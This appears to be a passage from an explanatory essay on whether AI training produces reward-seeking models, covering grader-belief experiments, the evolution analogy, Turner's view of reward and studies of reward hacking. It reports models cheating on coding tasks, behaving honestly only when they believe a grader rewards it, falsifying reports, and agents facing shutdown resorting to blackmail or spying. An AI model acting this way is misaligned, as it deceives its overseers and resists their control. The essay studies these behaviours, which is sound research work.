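The late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Most of its gap therefore came from becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is reassuring only as long as the model believes a grader is watching and cares about honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced the same pattern.

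To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular authority, then tried to identify that authority from the models' behaviour. This mostly worked, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Beliefs about the grader shifted one model's coding style by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For the other model, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

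These checks make it unlikely that the method measures only the quality of the documents. But the main evidence comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

A reward-seeker can be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes how a model may notice that it is in a safety test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. The model is then pursuing what it believes earns reward, which matches neither the real reward nor what its developers intended.

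### The argument from evolution

Several AI safety researchers, including Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, have used human evolution as a warning about AI training. Natural selection selected for fitness for millions of years, but it produced people who want food, sex, friendship and status. People now understand what fitness is, but most still don't try to maximise it. Many use contraception, and few men donate as much sperm as they can. Training a machine selects for reward in a similar way, so it may produce a machine with goals that only coincided with reward during training. Once the machine has new options, it may pursue those goals at the expense of what its designers wanted.

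Birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to replace the population, and they fell this low after people gained the means to have sex without having children. This fits the prediction that a learner's aims will diverge most from fitness when it gets new options. It is also a reply to the objection that evolution worked rather well, since there are over eight billion people.

It is less obvious which part of the human story corresponds to which part of AI training. There are two ways to match them:

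| Humans | If training is like evolution | If training is like one person's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Reward during training | What the designer wants |
| Innate rewards, such as sweetness | The aims the machine ends up with | The reward function |
| What a person comes to value | What the machine picks up later, in use | The aims the machine ends up with |

The warning usually relies on the middle column. If the right-hand column is a better match, the relevant evidence is how people's values develop from their innate rewards. Those values are neither random nor just a wish for more reward. Someone whose childhood affection for a parent began partly with food and comfort doesn't usually want to replace the parent with another source of food and comfort.

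### How training differs from evolution

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution is a poor guide to AI training because it selects genes and cannot shape a person's values directly. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, and the values a person learns are lost when they die. AI training directly adjusts the connections that produce the machine's behaviour in use.

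Our ancestors also had no concept of fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about its developers' intentions before reinforcement learning starts, and developers can add more. In a study led by Chloe Li, researchers trained models on documents that explained the reasons for their intended values, then on examples of good behaviour. They tested the models in scenarios where an AI agent about to be shut down could use blackmail or spying. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The researchers hadn't tested whether the effect survives heavy reinforcement learning.

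Rewards can also produce something like the intended behaviour well beyond the situations in which designers give them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, and later attempts to train it to be harmful had less effect.

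The o3 results weaken this reply in one respect. A model can use the same knowledge to predict what its developers intend and what its grader will reward, and the late version often followed what the grader would reward when the two conflicted. A reward-seeking model might also do well on most of those 53 tests by trying to give whatever answer it expected each test to reward. The resistance to later harmful training is better evidence that training had produced the intended traits.

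### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever processes in a learner led to it, and that it doesn't follow that the learner wants reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an AI rewarded for picking up rubbish. Training strengthens the circuits that make it grab nearby rubbish, and those circuits can work without representing reward at all.

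On this view, a machine won't necessarily seize control of its reward as soon as it can. A machine that values a clean floor would have a reason not to, because the altered reward might train it to stop cleaning. Turner's reply also weakens the argument from evolution, because we shouldn't expect a learner to share the criterion it was selected by. But it doesn't show that the learner's aims will be good.

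The program that ran past the coin fits Turner's account well, since it pursued neither the coin nor the reward. Højmark and colleagues also accept his general point, and count a model as reward-seeking only if beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. But their results show that reward can become something like a goal. Predicting the grader also leads to reward, so training can strengthen this strategy like any other. Whether it becomes dominant depends on how common it is at the start and how varied the training is, so Turner's argument alone is not enough to predict the outcome. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might instead pursue something close to reward, which would carry different risks.

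Turner's account also helps explain what models learn from cheating. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Models that were told during training that cheating was acceptable still cheated, but showed much less of the other bad behaviour. Cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the models learned alongside it.

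Cheating doesn't always spread in this way. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced part of the effect outside Anthropic in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. The results may differ partly because MacDiarmid and colleagues used invented documents to teach some of their models about ways to cheat before training them with rewards.
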